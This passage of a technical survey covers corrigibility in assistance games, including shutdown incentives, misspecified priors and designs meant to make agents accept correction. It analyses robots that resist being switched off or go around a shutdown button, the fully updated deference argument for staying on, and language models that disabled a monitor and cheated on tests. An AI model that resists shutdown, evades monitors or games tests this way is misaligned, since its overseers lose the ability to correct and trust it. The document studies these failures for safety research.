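3. Theorem 3: the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If she is, her current order is best under every θ that her past and present orders leave possible, and so under their average as well. If she isn't, Theorem 2 implies that the robot will eventually do better by disobeying.

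Suppose the menu has only fish and mushrooms, and Alice orders the dish she loves 80 percent of the time. A robot that always obeys earns 8 an evening. A robot that learns from her orders follows her first order. But once she has ordered fish two more times than mushrooms, the probability that she loves fish is still 0.8 after another order for mushrooms, so the robot cooks fish. In the long run it earns almost 10 an evening and follows 80 percent of her orders.

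If Alice never made a mistake, the robot would follow every order no matter how much it had learned. Its obedience would not depend on uncertainty by then, because a robot that knew her taste would serve the same dishes.

Milli and colleagues' 2017 simulations show the same pattern. At every step, the robot chose among 10 actions with 10 randomly drawn features, and the simulated human followed the exponential choice model with β = 2. The robot planned with the maximum likelihood estimate of θ, the value that best explained the human's orders. It earned more than an obedient robot, and its advantage approached the highest possible level as its obedience fell until it followed only the optimal orders. With a less rational human, the robot's advantage was eventually larger but took longer to develop because the orders contained less information.

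### When the robot's model is wrong

These results assume that the robot has the right list of features. Milli and colleagues also tested robots with extra or missing features. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and it still approached the highest possible advantage. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and it sometimes earned less than it would have by obeying every order.

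A missing feature can make a robot disobey. Suppose the robot can make Alice's soup with little, medium or a lot of salt, and considers only two possibilities, that she likes more salt or that she likes less. Medium is never the single best choice under either. If Alice orders medium every day, a robot that acts on whichever possibility fits her orders best treats each order as a mistake. Adding the possibility that she likes moderation would solve the problem. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a more complex model.

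The simpler method, maximum likelihood estimation of θ, has an advantage over the optimal policy when the robot is wrong about β, the human's rationality. The error only scales the estimate up or down, so the robot's choices stay the same. The same error can change the optimal robot's choices, because β determines how much weight the human's orders get relative to the prior. The maximum likelihood robot also follows the human's first order unless no θ could make that order the best one.

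Milli and colleagues use this property to detect missing features. Their robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether each could be the best choice under its model. If too many orders fail this test, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) later studied the problem with a real robot arm and human participants. In its example, a person pushes the arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance from the table. An ordinary Bayesian robot becomes more confident in whichever candidate explains the push least badly. The robot in the paper also estimates how well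 its candidates explain the person's behavior. If she seems to act at random under every candidate, it learns little from the push. An earlier version, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), reports that the method significantly reduced unintended learning while still learning from corrections the robot's candidates could explain.

The two methods respond differently to similar evidence. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys an order it can't explain, while the robot arm mostly keeps its old estimate of what the person wants. This keeps the arm from learning something false about her preferences, but she still doesn't get what she was asking for.

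Bobu and colleagues also describe a drawback of more complex models. The more candidates the robot has, the more likely it is that one will fit any given correction fairly well, even if all of them are wrong. The robot may then need much more evidence to discover that no candidate fits every correction. Extra features made the robot more obedient in the 2017 simulations, but they can also make it harder to notice that an important feature is missing.

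More data doesn't necessarily help if the robot's own actions determine what it sees. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, show that an agent with a misspecified prior can settle only on an action that remains best under whichever candidates in its prior most closely fit that action's results. Those results then give the agent no reason to try another action, although a better one may exist.

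### Newer work on obedience

Bobu and colleagues' experiments tested what a robot learns from a correction, not whether it obeys less as it becomes more certain. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig (2026) models an assistant that may override an instruction to prevent harm. Hornig identifies "safety traps", in which the assistant avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves what the human wanted, so a robot that is right to refuse an order may still be of little use.

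Current language models can fail in the opposite direction, by following instructions despite evidence that they are wrong. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave models instructions that pointed to the wrong place in a faulty program, and found that they followed them blindly. The tasks were single functions with clear tests, so the models had immediate evidence of the error. This doesn't contradict Milli and colleagues' theorems, which are about a robot that infers what a person wants and maximizes it. But we can't assume that a trained model becomes less obedient as evidence accumulates, or that its obedience is a sign of uncertainty.

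### Uncertainty that behavior can't resolve

Some candidates make the same predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. For example, Benavoli and colleagues' robot can learn from error-free comparisons which of two risottos the human prefers, but not by how much. Knowing the order is enough to choose between two recipes, but it may not be enough to choose between a safe recipe and one that could turn out very well or very badly.

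Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a more serious ambiguity. They split a person's behavior into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. If the planner is unknown, any reward function can explain any behavior. For example, if Alice orders fish every evening, she may like fish and choose what she likes, or she may dislike fish and consistently choose what she dislikes.

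| Her reward function | Her planner |
|---|---|
| She loves fish | Always picks what she likes most |
| She hates fish | Always picks what she likes least |
| She doesn't care | Picks fish out of habit |

All three explanations predict the same orders, so watching a thousand more dinners wouldn't help the robot choose between them. Watching her in other environments may not help either, because each planner can also explain her behavior there.

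Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favoring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so the explanation that Alice hates fish is about as simple as the explanation that she loves it. Explaining her choices by habit can be simpler still, because that requires only a description of her behavior, while a realistic account also has to separate her wishes from her mistakes. The designer has to add an assumption that can't come from observation, such as that people usually choose what they like.

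Suppose this assumption leads the robot to give a probability of 0.9 to Alice loving fish (worth 10) and 0.1 to her hating it (worth −10). Fish is then worth 8 on average, and this stays the same after any number of orders. By the averaging theorem, the robot behaves like one that is certain fish is worth 8. It may well remain uncertain forever, but if it can learn only from her behavior, which it can already predict, its uncertainty gives it no reason to ask, wait or defer.

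Other ambiguities are less stubborn. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that we know how the person chooses, using a version of the exponential choice model. Even with perfect knowledge of her policy π in one environment, every reward function of the following form explains it:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′)

The sum is over the next states s′, λ measures how random her choices are, and v(s) is the value to her of being in state s. We can choose v freely, so with 20 states there are 20 numbers that her behavior doesn't determine.

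For example, suppose Alice goes from the hall to the garden half the time and to the living room the other half. She may find them equally attractive, or she may dislike the walk to the garden, which is worth −9 to her, but enjoy the garden itself, which is worth 10 one step later. With γ = 0.9, these values cancel out. If γ were 0.5 and λ were 1, she would go to the garden only 2 percent of the time if she disliked the walk, but still half the time if she found the two places equally attractive.

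Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior under the same reward function with two different discount factors, or in two environments that differ enough, generally identifies the reward function up to a constant. So if the robot will see Alice in a different house, its uncertainty about why she goes to the garden can still affect what it does now. A designer therefore has to work out which observations could distinguish the remaining candidate reward functions, because the uncertainty stops mattering only if the robot will receive none of those observations.

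### When learning stops being worthwhile

A robot may also stop learning while there is still more to find out, because learning more would reduce its reward by more than it expects to gain. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied this with a shop that doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. Even if the shop follows the optimal policy, it may settle on the wrong price and never discover the mistake, which economists call incomplete learning.

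Suppose Alice's robot can make an omelette, which is always worth 6, or a curry. If she likes curry, it is worth 10 on the 80 percent of evenings when it turns out well and 0 on the rest, for an average of 8. If she doesn't like curry, it is always worth 0. She is equally likely to like curry or not, and γ is 0.9.

1. The robot tries the curry. This is expected to be worth 4 tonight, which is 2 less than the omelette, but a good reaction would prove that Alice likes curry and add 2 to every later dinner on average.
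2. If the evening goes badly, the probability that she likes curry falls from one half to one sixth.
3. Another try would now reduce tonight's expected reward by about 4.7 and add only 2.4 to the expected value of later dinners. The robot goes back to omelettes.
4. Omelettes reveal nothing about curry, so the probability stays at one sixth and the robot never tries it again.

If Alice likes curry, there is a 20 percent chance that she will never get it again because of one bad evening. A more patient robot is less likely to make this mistake.

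| Discount factor | Bad evenings before the robot gives up | Chance that it wrongly gives up if she likes curry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.8% |

The robot's reasoning is still sound here, since any other policy would have a lower expected reward under its prior. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, show that, under general conditions, an optimal agent's beliefs always settle, but not necessarily on the truth. According to *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012), a seller can fail to learn the true demand even if it can choose any price in a range. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, find that whether the agent eventually reaches the highest payoff depends on local details such as how smoothly payoffs vary with its actions.

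Discounting is essential to the bandit result. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that the standard optimal rule leads to complete learning when later rewards count as much as earlier ones. In *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, Easley and Kiefer (1989) prove that an agent that does discount can come arbitrarily close to the highest expected reward and still learn everything the data can reveal. Other policies equally close to optimal may lead to very different beliefs, so we can't tell from an agent's near-optimal performance whether it will keep learning.

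After the bad curry, the robot behaves as if it were certain that curry is worth 1.33 on average. But its uncertainty about whether Alice likes curry could still change its behavior again, unlike its uncertainty about whether she is choosing what she hates. If she offered to tell it, her answer would be worth about 3.3 to the robot in total. The robot would therefore accept an interruption with a penalty of 1 to hear the answer, even though it won't cook another curry to find out. Designers can bring the effect back by giving the robot an easier way to learn.

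### Uncertainty that keeps coming back

So far, Alice's taste has stayed the same. Now suppose the value of the action in the off-switch game has a 2 percent chance each week of switching between 3 and −5, regardless of what the robot does. The robot once knew for certain that the action was worth 3 and has learned nothing since. The table shows how its willingness to defer recovers.

| Weeks since the robot knew | Probability that the action is now harmful | Highest error rate at which it waits for Alice |
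|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 17% | 25% |
| 26 | 33% | 45% |

If Alice errs 10 percent of the time and the robot considers each week separately, it acts alone for three weeks and asks her in the fourth. It then asks every three weeks for as long as it works for her, provided she keeps approving. If the objective were fixed, the robot's reason to ask would have disappeared for good.

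The robot has to expect the change for this to work. Suppose the menu again has only fish and mushrooms, and Alice has ordered fish 20 more times than mushrooms. Her taste then changes, and she starts ordering mushrooms 80 percent of the time. A robot that assumes a fixed taste treats these orders as mistakes and keeps serving fish for about a month. A robot that allows for a 2 percent chance of change each day serves mushrooms after three such orders in a row. It still ignores a single unexpected order, so it doesn't obey blindly.

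But change doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep learning. *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* analyzes a seller whose demand curve shifts at random. Depending on the discount rate and how often demand shifts, the seller's best policy is either to experiment a lot and track the changes closely, or to experiment moderately and track them poorly. In the second case, the seller eventually gets stuck using only some of the available prices. A small change in either factor can switch the seller from one policy to the other.

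Feedback stays most valuable when the objective is new every time. In the game with the colored napkins, the robot can learn what each color means, but this doesn't reveal which dish Alice wants tonight. If fish and mushrooms remain equally likely, the napkin is worth 4 on the thousandth evening, as it was on the first evening the robot understood it. However, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if her wishes depend on earlier play, there are fundamental limits on what any algorithm can achieve.

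Many assistants work under similar conditions, because each new user or task brings a new objective. A coding assistant may learn what programmers usually want and still not know which tests the next program should pass. New circumstances can also renew uncertainty about a fixed objective, but only if they involve something the robot hasn't learned about. If a robot knows exactly how Alice feels about vases, finding one in another room doesn't make it uncertain, but finding her grandmother's letters may.

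A designer might exaggerate how often Alice's preferences change to keep the robot asking. Suppose the robot assumes a 10 percent chance of change each week when the true chance is 2 percent. A week after it was last certain, it will defer to Alice as long as she errs less than 16 percent of the time. She errs 10 percent of the time, so it asks her. This extra deference leaves Alice slightly worse off, because waiting for her is worth 2.64 on average, while acting alone would have been worth 2.84.

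## Whether an agent that expects to learn still accepts correction

A robot has less reason to let Alice stop it once it has learned what she wants, but it may also resist before it has learned anything, because being switched off would prevent it from finding out what she wants and acting on it. Yudkowsky made this argument in the Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference*. If the argument is sound, an agent can resist correction even while it is still uncertain about the objective.

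### The argument for staying on

The article begins with a hopeful proposal and then raises an objection to it. In the proposal, designers build an agent that is unsure of its objective and believes that people know something about that objective that it doesn't. When the designers want to shut the agent down, they can tell it that they will serve its objective better without it.

1. The agent considers three candidate reward functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, with probabilities P₁, P₂ and P₃. No single outcome is nearly the best under all three.
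2. Whichever candidate is correct, people left to themselves do fairly well by it. Call the outcome they would reach vᵢ if Uᵢ is correct.
3. At first the agent has five options. It can pursue U₁, U₂, U₃ or their average, or it can let people shut it down.
4. Each of the first four options produces one outcome x, whichever candidate is correct. The agent therefore prefers shutdown if Σ Pᵢ Uᵢ(vᵢ) > max Σ Pᵢ Uᵢ(x), where the maximum is over all the outcomes it could bring about.
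5. This can be true even if the agent is far more capable than people are, because vᵢ changes with the correct candidate and x doesn't.
6. Now add a sixth option: stay on, learn which candidate is correct, and then optimize it. If uᵢ is the best outcome the agent can achieve under Uᵢ, this is worth Σ Pᵢ Uᵢ(uᵢ).
7. An agent that can do anything people can do has Uᵢ(uᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(vᵢ) for every i. The sixth option is then at least as good as shutdown under every candidate.

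Suppose Alice is equally likely to want an apple, blueberry or cherry pie. The pie she wants is worth 10 if the robot bakes it and 7 if she does, because the robot is the better baker. The other two pies are worth 0, and a pie with all three fillings is worth 4 whatever she wants.

| Robot's option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess one filling | 3.3 |
| Bake the mixed pie | 4 |
| Switch off and let Alice bake | 7 |
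| Stay on, find out what she wants, then bake it | 10 |

The robot switches itself off if the last row is left out, even though it bakes better than Alice does. It stays on when the row is included. It is certain that Alice knows what she wants, and it is willing to listen to her, but her decision to switch it off is of no use to it.

A designer might try to rule out the sixth option by giving the robot uncertainty that it can't resolve. The article argues that this also removes the reason to shut down. If Alice would bake the same pie whichever candidate were correct, the robot could bake that pie itself, or one with a higher average value. Shutdown is attractive only if what she does depends on what she really wants, and in that case the robot can learn by watching her. If nothing the robot could observe bears on the objective, the averaging theorem applies, and the robot pursues R̄ without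 deferring to anyone. The robot might still have reason to shut down if it can't watch Alice closely enough, or if it would need so long to understand her that she would do better to start baking, but only while it learns slowly.

The robot starts resisting shutdown before it has learned anything. If γ is 0.9 and the robot needs three steps to find out which pie Alice wants, staying on is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, which is more than the 7 it expects if she bakes now. For a robot that needs four steps, staying on is worth only 6.56, so it lets her switch it off. Both robots know equally little about her taste at the start, but the first resists because it expects to find out sooner.

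Yudkowsky's article also makes the stronger claim that if we can predict that an agent will want to run things without us once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently capable agent can predict this too, and so behaves as if it had already updated. Conservation of expected evidence supports this for conclusions the agent can foresee, because a Bayesian that knows what it will come to believe already believes it. The robot in the kitchen can foresee that it will choose a pie well, though not which pie, and that is enough to make it stay on. The agent also has a reason to resist changes to how it learns, because, judged by its present learning rule, a new rule would lead it to the wrong objective.

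### A robot that can check for itself

In the off-switch game, Alice's decision is the robot's only source of information once the game has begun. If an action is again worth 3 with probability 0.7 and −5 with probability 0.3, and Alice makes the wrong decision with probability e, letting her decide is worth 2.1 − 3.6e. If the robot also has its own test, which gives the wrong answer with probability f, following the test is worth 2.1 − 3.6f, so the robot prefers the test whenever f is below e.

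If e is 0.1 and f is 0.02, Alice's decision is worth 1.74 and the test is worth 2.03. Delay can reverse this ranking. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a test that takes one step is worth 1.83, still more than Alice's decision, but a test that takes two steps is worth 1.64, so the robot leaves the decision to her.

The robot could also run the test and ask Alice. If the test and Alice make mistakes independently and she errs 10 percent of the time, her answer doesn't affect what the robot does once f is below about 7 percent. The robot acts after a favorable test even if she refuses, and holds back after an unfavorable one even if she approves.

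The conflict is sharper if Alice reaches for the switch before the robot has run its test. Her refusal lowers the probability that the action is good from 70 to 21 percent. Acting now would lose 3.4 on average, so the robot agrees with her that it shouldn't act. But if it stays on, runs the test with f = 0.02 and acts only on a favorable result, it expects to gain 0.53, compared with 0 if it is shut down for good. It would resist the switch for any f below about 0.13. An agent can therefore take full account of the evidence a correction provides about the action and still have a reason to prevent the shutdown that comes with it.

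This reason disappears if Alice never makes mistakes, because her refusal then proves that the action is harmful and the robot has nothing left to test. It also weakens if switching the robot off only pauses it. If she would let it run the test tomorrow, it loses at most a day. Designers who want a robot to accept interruptions can make them temporary so that it loses less, but this doesn't help when they want to shut the robot down because its objective is wrong.

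### Errors that the agent doesn't know about

The kitchen robot would serve Alice well because one of its three candidates is correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines robots whose designers have made a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. Carey adapts Milli and colleagues' model of a robot that receives orders.

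The human's reward depends on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. With probability 0.9, the robot has this reward function. With probability 0.1, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. It has the right probabilities for θ and thinks that the human errs less than 1 percent of the time, but it doesn't consider that the sign might be wrong.

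The faulty robot is very uncertain about its objective, since it doesn't know whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54. But the risky action beats the safe one either way, so no order can change the robot's choice. This is the case from the off-switch game in which the expected loss L is zero. The fault and θ = 1 occur together 5 percent of the time, and the human then loses 50. This lowers the expected total by 2.5, more than everything else in the game can add.

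Carey then adds a shutdown button and a series of fixes, and asks in each case whether the human has any strategy with a positive expected reward.

| Design | What the faulty robot does when θ is 1 | Can the human expect a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| No shutdown button | Takes the risky action whatever the order | No |
| Button that the robot may ignore | Ignores it, since being off is worth 0 | No |
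| Hard-coded obedience to the button | Shuts down when told | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same, with a way around the button | Goes around it, in case the human presses it | No |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does the correct robot | No, 0 |
| Compensation for shutting down, going around has a small penalty | Shuts down when told | Yes, 0.9 |
| Compensation for shutting down, going around has a small benefit | Goes around the button | No |

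The last two rows show tests of an indifference method, which gives the robot a reward for shutting down equal to the value it would have expected from carrying on after reaching the button. Whether this works depends on a trivial detail, such as whether the robot can reuse the button's parts. Carey considers a version that keeps the robot exactly indifferent throughout. The robot's choice is then often undefined, and breaking ties in the human's favor would make it defer whenever it could shut down, which leaves it no autonomy.

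The theorems about deference assume that the robot's posterior is correct, so they don't cover these robots. A robot with the wrong reward function also has the wrong posterior, and more evidence about θ doesn't correct it. Milli and colleagues' robot keeps obeying orders that it can't explain, but this doesn't always help. Carey imagines a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. To the robot, the human seems to choose the same action every time, so it concludes that its model is perfect and performs the bad one indefinitely. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never obeys the order to shut down.

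Carey chose the numbers to make the point, and the overall results depend on them. In the first game, the human would gain on average if the fault occurred less than about 6 percent of the time. But the faulty robot behaves the same way however rare the fault is, and people need a shutdown button for the rare cases. Carey therefore wants a small, verified module that can override the rest of the system. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and some small incentive to keep it. The paper suggests that such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

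### A wrong prior or a wrong refusal

Defenders of assistance games reply that the problem comes from the agent's prior and has little to do with learning. In Yudkowsky's example, what people really want isn't among the three candidates. If it were, the agent would refuse to shut down because it expected that shutting down would leave people worse off by their own standards. If the agent is right, shutting down would be a mistake, as it would be for the robot that bakes a better pie than Alice. If it is wrong, it has made an ordinary error of judgment, which more capable agents should make less often. It is also hard to say why a rational agent should keep deferring to people when it has good evidence that they are mistaken.

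This is a good reply to the claim that learning is harmful in itself. It is weaker against Carey, because the faulty robot reasons correctly from a reward function with the wrong sign. A more capable robot with the same reward function would do the same damage more efficiently. Whether a refusal is a mistake depends on what people want, and the agent can judge this only through its prior. The defenders also grant that a capable system may hold false beliefs because of a bug, or because developers selected it more for effective action than for accurate beliefs.

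Russell defended assistance games in an exchange with Yudkowsky published by Astral Codex Ten. In the article's version of the problem, an AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When a programmer shouts and runs for the off switch, the AI concludes that it has the wrong color, asks which color is right and carries on. Russell objects that an AI could be this sure of something so wrong only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every other objective. A sensible design starts from a weak prior, which rules out very little, and converges gradually.

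Russell also argues that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action, so the off-switch game applies to it. If staying on could do any harm, for example because the robot is blocking a railway line, the robot should propose staying on and let the human decide. If staying on is certain to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with the robot doing so.

The kitchen example shows how much this reply can achieve. Suppose there is a fourth possibility, that the robot has a fault and will set the kitchen on fire if it stays on, at a loss of 100. Alice would reach for the switch 95 percent of the time if there were a fault, and 1 percent of the time otherwise. The robot prefers to be off, which is worth 7, once the probability of a fault exceeds 2.7 percent. Since her reaching for the switch multiplies the odds of a fault by 95, the robot will then prefer to be off even if it initially gave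 a fault a probability of only 0.03 percent. If the loss were 1,000, an initial probability of 0.003 percent would be enough. This fits the suggestion in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that we should treat corrigibility as a matter of degree, because an imperfect version may still protect people from the worst outcomes.

The calculation also shows that the reply works only if the robot gives the fault some probability above zero and reads Alice's behavior correctly. If the robot starts at exactly zero, it won't change its mind however often she reaches for the switch. A robot that thinks she would reach for the switch half the time when nothing is wrong needs a starting probability of about 1.5 percent, some fifty times as high. The robot can defer only over errors that its designers thought to include, directly or as part of some broader class. Carey points out that reasoning over all possible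 worlds and values is intractable, so any real system will rely on approximations, which may leave out the error that matters.

Yudkowsky replies to Russell that an agent can stop listening while still uncertain, once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, and that it then maximizes the average of the remaining candidate objectives. He expects this average to be far from what people value for any learning rule anyone can currently write down. Armstrong and Mindermann's result partly supports this worry, since a broad prior can contain candidates that no behavior can distinguish, but it doesn't show how far the average would be from human values.

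Russell thinks the remaining error could be small. If the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that gives people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they would probably still do far better than they would on their own. He is right to measure the error by its results. The agent would still refuse to shut down, but people would lose little as a result. They could lose much more if the objective merely resembles the true one, because an agent that leaves out a single consideration, such as whether Alice is allergic to eggs, may sacrifice it completely.

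Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much progress it is to have an agent learn values instead of writing them down. Astral Codex Ten had objected that learning values only moves the problem, since someone still has to get the learning rule right. Russell compares this objection to saying that a square-root algorithm is no progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argues that a perfect rule would produce an agent that never needs correcting, and that an agent with a slightly wrong rule would still not let anyone correct it.

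By one account, Russell accepts that inferring human values may be very hard in the limit, but thinks that cognitive science might keep up with AI, so that the best available model of people at each stage would be good enough for the machines of that stage. This is plausible if the method only has to work for a short time, or if AI does much of the research on human cognition. It would also give designers a reason to test what a system has learned before they rely on it. Some critics ask why a designer with a good prior wouldn't update it on all the available evidence and inspect the result before building the agent. Designers should do this as far as they can, but some uncertainty will remain, and the agent can use that uncertainty to recognize when it should ask.

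A more skeptical view is that an agent uncertain about its objective still needs a procedure for learning values that would give the right answer after unlimited data, and that finding one is the hard part. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they doubted that anyone would find such a procedure and wanted agents that would accept correction without it. An agent whose willingness to be corrected depends on the procedure doesn't meet that goal. On this view, uncertainty about the objective may help with misunderstandings about what people want, but it does little to prevent the worst failures, because an AI needs little understanding of human preferences to know that people don't want to be killed.

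The disagreement depends on whether an agent could end up with a model of human values that is wrong in a way no evidence would correct, as Astral Codex Ten also notes. If it could, the agent would resist correction when people most need to correct it. Otherwise, deference may fade without much harm, because the agent will need less correction by then. Carey's examples show that such an error is possible, though none of the arguments above establishes how likely it is. The examples also show that an agent's own uncertainty isn't a reliable warning, since the faulty robot is very unsure about θ. A designer who relies on uncertainty to keep an agent correctable therefore depends on the prior both for the agent to learn the right objective and for it to notice when it has learned the wrong one.

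### Designs that don't depend on uncertainty alone

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) converts almost any goal into a version under which the agent accepts changes to its goal. The agent can refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to prevent them in other ways. Its new reward for an action is the return it would expect under the original goal if it took that action and refused updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent considers only the reward for its present step, so it gains nothing by protecting its future. The original goal must not reward its own preservation, updates must arrive through designated channels, and interfering with those channels must carry at least a small penalty. Under these and some technical conditions, Hudson proves that the agent accepts updates and performs as well as before until one arrives. In a small grid world where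 a tile triggered a shutdown request 90 percent of the time, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89 percent of 64 training runs, while four alternatives did so in at most 9 percent. Hudson also gave language models programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time with the original goal and 1 percent of the time when the prompt described the transformed goal. They still cheated about 90 percent of the time, which is consistent with the design, since the transformation makes a bad goal correctable but doesn't improve it. The experiment changed only the prompt, so we don't yet know how well the method would work in training a large model.

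In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks five objectives: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait. In a single round, the agent therefore always waits for approval when it can, however unreliable the human is and whatever each of them knows. Its deference no longer depends on its prior, but it also no longer judges whether the human is worth deferring to, so it would wait for a toddler's permission as readily as for Alice's. The proof that people benefit assumes a vigilant human, who always switches the agent off when going ahead looks worse than stopping. Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to imperfectly learned objectives, with an upper bound on the probability of failure.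 But the extended theorem requires every safety margin to exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor γ. Given how the weights are ordered, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9, and the bound then grows more than ninefold with each additional round. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that plans ahead.

In their December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues keep the uncertainty and add incomplete preferences and a strict priority for shutdown orders. With incomplete preferences, the robot learns several utility functions instead of one, and treats two options as incomparable when each is better in some respect. Deferring to a rational human is then never worse for the robot than acting alone. If the human also makes real mistakes, whether deferring is better again depends on the case. Shutdown orders need strict priority because the robot can outweigh any finite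 bonus for obeying by doing more work. With a bonus of 100, it would ignore an order to stop if it could finish 34 more tasks worth 3 each. Benavoli and colleagues instead have the robot compare options first by whether they comply with the human's instruction to shut down or stay on, and consider the task only to break ties. They prove that such a robot neither blocks a shutdown that the human wants nor causes one that the human doesn't. The proof assumes that the value of obeying is independent of the task and that people make no mistakes about the shutdown instruction itself. The designers also have to build the priority in, since the robot may not learn it reliably from examples of people's choices. How to implement it in a real system remains an open problem, as does the case of an agent that accepts a loss now to gain control of the shutdown button later.
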